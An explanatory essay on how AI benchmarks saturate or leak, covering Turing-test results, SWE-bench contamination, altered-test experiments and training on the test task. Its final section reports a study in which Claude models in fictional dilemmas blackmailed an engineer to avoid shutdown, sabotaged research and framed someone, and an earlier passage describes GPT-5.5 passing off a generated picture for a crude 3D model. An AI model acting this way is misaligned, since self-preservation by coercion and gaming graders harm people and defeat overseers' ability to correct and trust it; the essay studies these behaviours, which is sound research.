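Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real person. A rate of 50% would have meant they couldn't tell the two apart. In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that threshold even without the persona, as judges were right 64% of the time.

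The reaction looked like the AI effect. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said of the Turing test that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that it increasingly measures how humanlike a system is. But this reason for rethinking the test predates the result. Block argued in 1981 that even perfect conversation wouldn't prove intelligence, and the cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the test detects only a specifically human kind of intelligence.

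The data also support Bergen. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without giving it any new ability to reason. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it was far more capable at almost everything else. Judges tended to take spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, so a machine could score higher by appearing less able. A capable model could fail the test and then pass it by acting better, so neither result was good evidence of its intelligence.

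People don't have to pass the Turing test to count as intelligent either. When judges had to choose between a person and the persona version of GPT-4.5, they identified the person as the human only 27% of the time, but nobody concluded that these people couldn't think.

A commenter on a forum page about *Large language models pass the Turing test* objected that nobody should say AI had passed until it did so under stricter conditions. We should be suspicious if a critic thinks of longer conversations only after a machine has succeeded in short ones. But Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor agreed on two-hour interviews for a bet in 2002, and anyone who has held to their rules since then hasn't changed the standard. Jones and Bergen later tripled the length of the conversations to 15 minutes, with 205 new participants. Judges still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, compared with 17% for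 ELIZA.

Unlike a chess engine, GPT-4.5 could also translate, write programs and explain a joke, so a critic couldn't dismiss it as a machine built only to pass the Turing test. People were right to conclude that the test is a poor measure of general intelligence, but it didn't follow that the models passing it were narrow.

### Standards revised in 2026

Some researchers have tried to repair the Turing test. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) proposes a "symmetric" version with several people and several AIs. Its stated reasons are that the original is hard to standardize, open to adversarial tricks and a limited proxy for general intelligence. All three criticisms predate the 2025 result. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5 served as both judges and respondents, alongside 3,824 people who each made one judgement. Such designs put people and machines in the same position,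 which helps with the second question, but they still test only conversation.

The release of the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026 is a more informative case, and it does well on all three questions. Chollet had already objected in 2019, before any language model could do the ARC Prize Foundation's earlier puzzles, that developers can buy skill. The switch to games therefore doesn't look like just another retreat, even though it came after frontier models had done well on those puzzles. People could solve all the games, while frontier models almost completely failed.

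GPT-6 Astra then nearly mastered the games in September, and the same questions now guard against dismissing its result unfairly. Anyone who accepted the games as a fair test in March needs a reason to discount that result. They could cite the foundation's warning, made before the model succeeded, about training on generated look-alikes. To establish that their doubt is a correction and not bias, they would have to show that the model fails at new games that people find no harder than the originals.

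### What each side can take from the AI effect

The history supports the argument about fixed suites mainly by showing how often informed people misjudged what a task requires. Hofstadter knew a great deal about both minds and programs, and he was sincerely wrong about chess. So experts' confidence that nobody could master some new suite without general intelligence is weak evidence. But the withdrawals are not themselves evidence that machines lack general intelligence, because each was a decision that is only as good as the reasons for it. The corrections about chess and conversation also don't show that the next proxy will fail, especially since the famous cases are the surprising ones.

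Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that language models already have general intelligence. They and other defenders of benchmark scores can fairly complain, from the same history, that no result could count against sceptics who may always revise the standard after a success. The experiments also make it plausible that some sceptics have a personal stake in the answer. A motive doesn't make an objection false, though, and companies that sell AI systems have a stake in the opposite answer. Both sides can reduce the suspicion by writing down, before a system takes a test, what score would change their minds and which further tasks they would expect it to do.

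## The record of benchmarks being saturated

To estimate how often AI systems exhaust benchmarks, we need a larger sample than famous cases such as chess and the Turing test, and one not chosen for fame. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) assembled 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They started with the tests that AI companies used in reports on their own models between January 2022 and November 2025, then added others to cover more languages and formats. On 29 of the 60, the leading models' scores were so close together that the benchmark could hardly distinguish between them.

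### An index of saturation

To measure how closely the top models bunch together, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a benchmark with n items,

SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly how much the gap would vary by chance if testers drew a different set of questions. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead of the usual n so that a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items don't dominate the results. The index S equals 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high.

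Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, so √n is 20. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%, SE is √[(0.0475 + 0.0651)/20], or about 0.075. Dividing the 0.02 gap between the scores by SE gives an R of about 0.27, and S is about 0.93. If the fifth-best model scores only 80%, SE is about 0.10, R is about 1.47 and S falls to about 0.11.

Of the 29 benchmarks with an index of at least 0.7, 14 reached 0.9. One was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The paper that introduced the problems in 2021 reported a best score of 6.9%, by GPT-2. In the scores that Akhtar and colleagues collected, the top five models all scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

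The index doesn't measure how close the scores are to the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the scores of later models may diverge again. The leading models may therefore have similar scores on some of the 29 benchmarks without having mastered them.

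The count also depends on the square root. With the usual formula, the scores of 95% and 93% would give an index of about 0.24, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to that formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring band. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for deciding how many are saturated.

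### Which benchmarks saturate

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% had a high saturation index, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. This difference could be due to chance, but age had one of the most consistent effects in a regression, which estimates the influence of several properties at once.

The other consistent effect was that benchmarks with more items were less saturated. A larger test can detect smaller differences between models, but this result also follows partly from the formula. If the benchmark with scores of 95% and 93% had 40,000 items instead of 400, its index would be 0.49 instead of 0.93, even with the same models.

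Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Chollet's ARC puzzles were one example, although frontier models have since done well on them. Whether a benchmark used free-form or multiple-choice answers made no clear difference to saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between benchmarks with public and private test questions, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy. If secrecy halved the chance of a high index from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four private benchmarks would still have a high index about a quarter of the time.

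Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that none of these associations establishes a cause. They suspect that developers gradually adapt their models to a fixed test. But models also improve for other reasons as a benchmark ages, which would produce the same trend.

They regard saturation as a problem only when it hides remaining weaknesses. If a benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, they take scores near its ceiling as a sign of "genuine task mastery" and say that people can consider the task solved. The record is therefore compatible with models having mastered many of these tasks, which the argument about fixed suites allows. It doesn't support the view that models have cheated on most saturated benchmarks.

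### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 expert-level questions across many academic subjects. The makers discarded questions that leading models of the time could answer, and the best model scored 8% on the rest.

*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 53% on the exam in independent testing, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model's successor scored 74.2% in November. The other three models in that comparison scored between 57.2% and 67.7%, so the exam still separates the leading models.

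Models could use tools when they scored 74.2% but not when they scored 8%, so better models don't account for the whole increase. If the tools include web search, a model may also find pages that discuss the questions, unless the testers block those pages.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses paid work instead of exam questions. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the work that a professional delivered. One job was to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another was to make a one-minute animated advertisement. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

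Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's. The AI succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI succeeds. Mazeika and colleagues published only ten projects and kept the other 230 private to prevent contamination.

In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 the following summer. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the figure as 16.1% when it covered the results in July. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or nearly a hundred projects.

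The testers also gave the later models more help. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original limit as $30 in computing costs per project. The limit in the summer tests was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. Each model also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized its work until the work was good enough or the budget ran out. The first scores might have been higher with the same support.

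The choice of grader also affects scores. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude. A grader would have to open the model to discover this. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and adjusted it to match the human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human graders, and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%.

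A low automation rate would not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. The standard for each project is a specialist's work, and the index covers 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation and audio editing. Few people could do all of these at a professional level, so most people would also fail most of the projects.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from SWE-bench, each reviewed by three software developers. A model receives real code with a description of a fault and has to repair the fault. It succeeds if the repaired code passes hidden tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimated that 5–10% of the problems still contained errors despite the review, and Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

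OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons for abandoning it.

OpenAI's engineers examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Often the hidden tests checked for a detail that the description left out. One set of tests required a new function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. A model that solved every problem except the faulty ones would score 84%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could earn by skill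 alone.

A model trained on the published solutions can exceed that limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't explicitly requested in the problem description. The model's written reasoning included the statement that this parameter was probably added in a particular version of Django, the software involved. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could also recall details of some problems or solutions, so OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

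OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The best score on the 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of these problems were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

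The 80.3% score is higher than we would expect from skill alone. OpenAI's AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of the problems to be broken, including 4.1% whose tests were too lenient. If models had failed all the broken problems except those with lenient tests, they could have scored at most about 77%, so they must have passed some of the other broken problems by a lucky guess, by following the conventions of the surrounding code, or from memory.

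### Three explanations of a rising curve

Benchmark scores can rise because models are becoming more capable in general, because developers target the test, or because test items leak into the training data. All three produce the same rising curve on the original benchmark, but they would lead to different results on a successor benchmark that tests a similar ability.

| Explanation | First scores on the successor | What happens next |
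|---|---|---|
| General progress | About as high as on the old benchmark, if the new one is no harder | Scores rise together on many tests, including ones nobody prepared for |
| Effort aimed at the test | Much lower, if the successor calls for different methods | Scores rise once developers turn to the new test, but less elsewhere |
| Leaked items | Lower, even on items of the same kind and difficulty | Scores recover only as models improve or the new items leak |

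These explanations can all be partly true of the same curve. For example, training a model on thousands of programming problems targets a programming benchmark, but it may also make the model better at programming in general.

When successors appeared, the first scores on them were far below the best scores on the older benchmarks:

| Older benchmark | Its best scores when the successor appeared | Successor | First best score | Later best score |
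|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Above 90% | Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 74.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 75% | SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% |

These drops are weaker evidence against general progress than they look, because the successors were also harder. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that models could already answer, so a low first score was almost guaranteed. SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic problems. The lower scores may therefore reflect harder questions rather than models' preparation for the older benchmarks. To separate the two, researchers need new items that are as hard as the old ones, as in experiments with fresh test items.

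Leaked test items probably inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified, but they can't explain most of the progress on newer tests. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% even though 230 of its 240 projects were private. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution word for word.

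General progress is harder to distinguish from effort aimed at particular tasks. Software repair is valuable to AI companies, and computers can check the results automatically, so developers have a reason to train for it and can do so cheaply. The freelance projects are harder to train for because they vary widely and need human graders. The large improvement on these projects suggests that models became more capable over a wide range of work, although the extra time, money and software also helped.

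Even so, rapid progress on successor benchmarks doesn't show that any one system is general. When SWE-Bench Pro appeared, the leading model on SWE-bench Verified scored about 75% on that older test. The model that scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro was a later one, whose developers could already know what kind of problem to expect. In Chollet's terms, successive models mastering the latest benchmark is evidence about the process that produces them, which includes the developers. For evidence about a particular model, we need its score on a kind of task that appeared after its training was complete.

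By that standard, the low first scores are the best evidence in the record. xAI's Grok 4 scored 99.0% on MATH-500 and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but completed only about 2% of the freelance projects. A person with those exam results would probably also struggle with most of the projects, for lack of training in design or animation. But that person could usually learn one of these trades, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether Grok 4 could. The safest conclusion is that high scores on two respected tests were poor evidence of competence at paid work.

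More recent models have started higher on some new tests. GPT-6 Astra was already in use in September 2026, and in Anthropic's comparison it scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark released that October. Programming was already a familiar kind of task, so the score is evidence of transfer to new and harder problems but not to a new field.

### What correct answers can still reveal

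When every leading model answers an item correctly, scores on that item no longer distinguish the models, but their written solutions still might. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether these solutions could predict how well a model would do on harder items.

The researchers simulated saturation using past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. They treated an item as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. They then used newer models' correct solutions to these easy items to predict the models' ability on the remaining, harder items. They measured that ability with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together.

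The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and decides which came from the more capable model. Its mean squared error in estimating the ability of 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the models' scores. Because those scores were all perfect, the baseline gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. The typical error was about 0.5 units of ability for pairwise judging and about 1.2 for the baseline. Judging one transcript at a time, or using simple features such as length and style, was not reliably better than the baseline.

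The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed that new models were no better than the average of the previous half-year. A forecaster who expected the usual rate of improvement might also have beaten it. But the result supports the idea, central to both Block and Chollet, that systems with equal scores can differ in important ways in how they reach their answers. In science, for example, hiding the models' reasoning from the judge raised its error from 0.27 to 0.94.

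Pairwise judging worked best in programming, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. The improvements in science and mathematics were not statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the test on earlier periods in those two fields, the method did not beat the baseline in four of ten cases.

The worst failure came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The judges had only older models for comparison and underestimated the reasoning models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models released in the same period. Removing the long reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37. The automated judge for the freelance projects, by contrast, rated new models too highly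 after its makers had adjusted it to older ones. In both cases, a method that worked on familiar models became unreliable when new models behaved differently.

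## Experiments that change the test or train for it

Rising benchmark scores can reflect general progress, effort aimed at the test or leaked answers. We can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed, but experiments can help. Researchers can keep the system the same and change the test, for example by writing new questions of the same kind, to see whether a skill depends on particular items or wording. They can also keep the test the same and change the system's training, to see how much of a score preparation can produce and whether that preparation helps with anything else.

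Scores usually fall on an altered test, but the fall can have several causes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split it into three parts, which amount to

old score − new score = adaptation + difficulty + chance

Scores can fall from an old test to a new one because of adaptation, difficulty or chance. Adaptation is the part of the old score that came from tuning systems to the old items, and it is the only one of the three that indicates developers prepared for the test. Difficulty is the drop that even a system new to both tests would show because the new items are harder. Chance is the effect of which items each test happens to contain, and it shrinks as tests get longer.

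### New photographs for old classifiers

Recht and colleagues studied ImageNet, a collection of photographs that classifiers sort into 1,000 categories. For almost a decade, developers had adjusted their classifiers after checking scores on the same test photographs. As the leaderboard attack showed, this kind of reuse can raise a classifier's score without making the classifier better.

The researchers built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs of the same categories from Flickr, uploaded in about the same years, paid crowd workers to check the labels, and sampled 10,000 pictures. Then they ran dozens of existing classifiers on both sets. Accuracy fell by 11–14 percentage points, as in these cases:

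| Classifier | Original photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best on the original set | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors, an older method without deep networks | 35.1% | 24.1% |

With 10,000 photographs, chance can explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy. Adaptation to the old photographs doesn't fit the pattern well either. PNASNet's lead over the older AlexNet grew from 26.4 points on the old photographs to 28.2 on the new ones, and the order of the classifiers hardly changed. If later developers had mostly been fitting the old photographs, their progress would have shrunk on the new ones. Across all the classifiers, each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories,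 the figure was 1.7.

The remaining explanation is difficulty. Recht and colleagues recovered the original scores almost exactly when they used only the easiest of their candidate photographs, so small choices in cleaning the data made a large difference.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found one way that harder pictures got into the new set. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the two sets on how often workers agreed that a picture matched its label, but a few workers' votes are a noisy measure. If 70% of all workers would accept a certain blurry picture, there is still a 15% chance that at least nine of ten randomly chosen workers will accept it. Raw Flickr results contain many such pictures, so more of the new ones got high agreement scores by luck. After Engstrom and colleagues measured agreement again and corrected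 for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

According to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), the new photographs also differ in that more of them have several valid labels. If a picture shows a desk with a keyboard on it and the official answer is "desk", a classifier that answers "keyboard" loses the point even though its answer is also correct.

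So after ten years of reuse, adaptation accounts for at most a few points. This is evidence against the view that benchmark scores reflect only test preparation. But the new photographs came from the same website and the same 1,000 categories, so the result applies only to what Chollet calls local generalization.

### Fresh arithmetic problems

Contamination is a further worry with language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked for it in GSM8k, a popular set of word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style and kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

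They took more trouble than most to rule out difficulty as an explanation:

- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem from a set of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 old ones and 4.36 new ones, so the new problems may have been slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

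The models with the largest drops lost about 8% in accuracy on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral family lost accuracy at nearly every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. The frontier models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or nothing.

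Memorization explains only part of the score, even for models that clearly did worse on the new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

The frontier models may have avoided a drop in score because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because a model that can do the sums doesn't need to remember the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data only for its largest model.

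### Altered tests for newer models

More recent studies have changed benchmarks in subtler ways. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in existing benchmarks. The 34 models it tested were less accurate on the reworded questions, but their ranking changed little. A buyer choosing between two models could still trust the ranking, but not the scores themselves.

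Larger drops appear on harder material. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on fresh variants of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Every model did worse on variants of the 2024 problems, by an average of 14.2 points. Competition writers choose numbers that work out neatly, so the variants could have been harder than the originals. To check this, *VeRA* used the same method to make variants of Beyond-AIME, a set of similar difficulty that has circulated much less. Scores fell 13.2 points more on the 2024 problems than on this control, so the method of making variants accounts for only about one point of the drop.

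Scores also fell more on the older problems, as we would expect if those problems had spent longer in circulation. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the variants, scores fell by 12.8 points on the 2024 competition and 6.9 on the 2025 one. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, the drops were 15.1 and 6.3 points. The main weakness is that a year's competition has only 30 problems, so 14 points is about four of them. The paper's margin of error, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects how much the models differed from one another. It doesn't cover the possibility that a few variants happened to be harder for all of them.

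*MemoReason* (2026) tested whether models rely on memory even when a document gives them the information they need. Nine models answered questions about documents, first with the real names and then with fictitious ones. A model that remembers when a famous person was born can work out the person's age without reading carefully, but it can't do so for an invented person with different dates. When the change of names also changed the answer, all nine models did significantly worse. When the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. Unfamiliar names alone were therefore not the main problem, and the models seem to have relied on facts they already knew.

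Testers can also remove suspect items instead of replacing them. *BenchChecker* (2026) did this for the ten leading entries on two programming leaderboards. Scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, whose problems are generally harder. On SWE-bench Verified, the loss was below 10% for repairs that take a person less than an hour, but above 20% for those that take one to four hours.

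Removing problems can exaggerate the effect. Suppose a system solves 80 of 100 problems, and testers remove 20 of those 80. Its score drops to 60 out of 80, or 75%, even if it could have solved all 20 without having seen them before. This can't easily produce a drop of 55.9%, but it may account for a good part of the smaller drops.

Together with GSM1k, these studies suggest that remembered answers matter most on problems beyond a model's ability. In 2024, strong models did no worse on new school arithmetic problems than on published ones, but later models did considerably worse on new competition problems and long repairs. Leaked items can therefore inflate a model's score on a hard benchmark even when the same model's score on an easy one reflects its ability.

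### The Atari suite from release to altered games

In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets programs play games for the Atari 2600 console. They presented it as a platform for evaluating general agents, since one system would have to cope with many different games. Researchers later settled on 57 games as a standard suite. For each one they report

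human-normalized score = (system − random play) / (human − random play)

A score of 0% matches random button-pressing, and 100% matches a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours.

*Agent57* (2020) reports that DeepMind's system of the same name was the first to score above 100% on every game. Earlier systems were far above human level on most games but failed on a few, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing, where rewards come rarely or late. Agent57 learned a range of playing styles, from trying new things to exploiting what already worked, and a selection routine decided which to favour at each stage of training. On Skiing it only narrowly beat the tester, scoring −4,203 against −4,337.

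Agent57 mastered the Atari suite with a separate network for each game, and each network needed an enormous amount of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its scores in the game Alien, where random play earns about 228 points and the human tester earned 7,128. After a billion frames, or about six months of continuous play, Agent57 scored 3,094, which is 42% of human level if random play counts as zero. After 90 billion frames, or 48 years, it scored 252,890, about 37 times human level on the same scale. A successor called MEME reached 83,683 in a billion frames, so better methods can greatly reduce the practice needed.

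Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, investigated what the networks had learned about the games by making the games easier. Earlier researchers had tested agents on harder versions, where a drop in performance may only reflect the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues could remove or freeze parts of a game by overwriting the console's memory while the game ran. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts.

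A clear example is Pong, a simple video game version of table tennis. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. When the opponent stood still after returning the ball, agents that relied on this cue began to miss. An image showing which parts of the screen influenced an agent hadn't exposed the shortcut, because it highlighted the ball and both paddles.

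Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained with several well-known methods, but did not test Agent57. Each agent had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. For comparison, about 130 people recruited online practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version for 15.

On 15 games with one alteration each, people did better on 13, slightly worse on one and clearly worse on one. The agents' scores fell sharply on most of them. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard methods, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. Over a wider set of about 30 alterations, however, its average score stayed above that of expert human players. Agents that received a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels handled colour changes well but still did badly when the rules changed.

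An agent that gets worse when the cars stop has learned something much narrower than how to cross a road. This is good evidence that skill at a game in the suite needn't transfer even to an easier version of that game. The same is probably true of Agent57, since its networks also practised only the original games, but this is an inference.

People had some advantages over the agents in this comparison. They always played the altered game last and could keep learning during their 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were fixed. They also already knew what roads and cars are, which Chollet would count among their priors. These advantages can explain some of the human improvement, but not why the agents did so badly on games that had become easier.

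People did clearly worse on only one game, Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, or had learned a safe route that no longer worked. A drop on an unfamiliar variant shows that a player's skill depended on something the change removed. It doesn't prove that the player lacks general intelligence, since people may also pick up habits that fit only one maze. To learn more, testers would have to give people the same variant and let the system practise it, because a generally intelligent player should recover quickly.

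### Training on the items themselves

The crudest way to prepare a system for a test is to train it on the test. Rylan Schaeffer satirized this practice in his 2023 paper *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, which describes a language model called phi-CTNL (pronounced "fictional"). The model has one million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the small models it parodies, and is trained on fewer than 100,000 tokens, all from benchmarks. It outperforms every large model by getting perfect scores on those benchmarks.

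The phi-CTNL paper is a joke, but a model of the size it describes does have ample room to store the test answers. At about 17 bits per token, 100,000 tokens take up 1.7 million bits, while a million 16-bit parameters can hold 16 million. But phi-CTNL is trained only on test items, so its results can't show how far a few leaked items raise the score of a model that was also trained on a large part of the internet.

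### Training on the task

Developers can prepare a model for a test without using its questions, by training it on others of the same type. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They call it "training on the test task" and don't regard it as cheating, since developers have good reason to teach a model to do what people will ask of it.

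"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models, which lack the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. They ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. When trained with the same amount of computing, models from after November 2023 did much better than older ones on MMLU and GSM8k. Around that time, developers had begun to mention adding questions and answers to their training data.

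The researchers then gave all 56 models the same further training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8k about 600,000 math problems. If newer models were better at learning from ordinary text, they should have kept their lead. But it disappeared, mostly because the older models improved so much.

This could still be a coincidence of timing, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the gap on purpose. They trained copies of the older models on the practice questions and compared them with the untouched originals. The table gives each group's advantage in percentage points, at equal computing cost:

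| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further equal practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A further test made leaked questions an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when the researchers checked which answer a model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice, with lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Memory of the answers would have helped in both formats, so the newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests.

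This strongly supports the first premise of the argument about fixed suites, that builders can prepare for tasks when they know what kind to expect. It also makes many comparisons between developers unreliable, because one model may score higher than another only through more practice. Some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size developed gradually when smaller models had practised the task.

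But the same data suggest that scores reflect more than preparation. After equal practice, models trained with more computing power still scored higher. Computing power and the models' starting point accounted for about 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8k scores. Practice therefore brought out something that larger models had more of. Practice at answering with a letter teaches a model nothing about history or medicine, but practice on 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach it some mathematics.

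The models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters, so we can't infer from the results how much of a 2026 model's score comes from practice.

### The same score from narrow and broad training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training for one benchmark helps elsewhere, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had not done, but it studied good behaviour instead of ability. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes acted badly in invented dilemmas. For example, a model in a fictional office might blackmail an engineer after being told that engineers were about to shut it down. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different data and repeated the test.

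| Further training | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models did equally well on this test but differed on a separate, broader audit, in which an automated system looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

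This result is unusually direct evidence for the argument about fixed suites. Two models that began as identical copies reached the same score through different training, but only one had improved more widely, and nobody could have told which from the score. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on cases like those in the test makes it harder for developers to detect the problem that remains.

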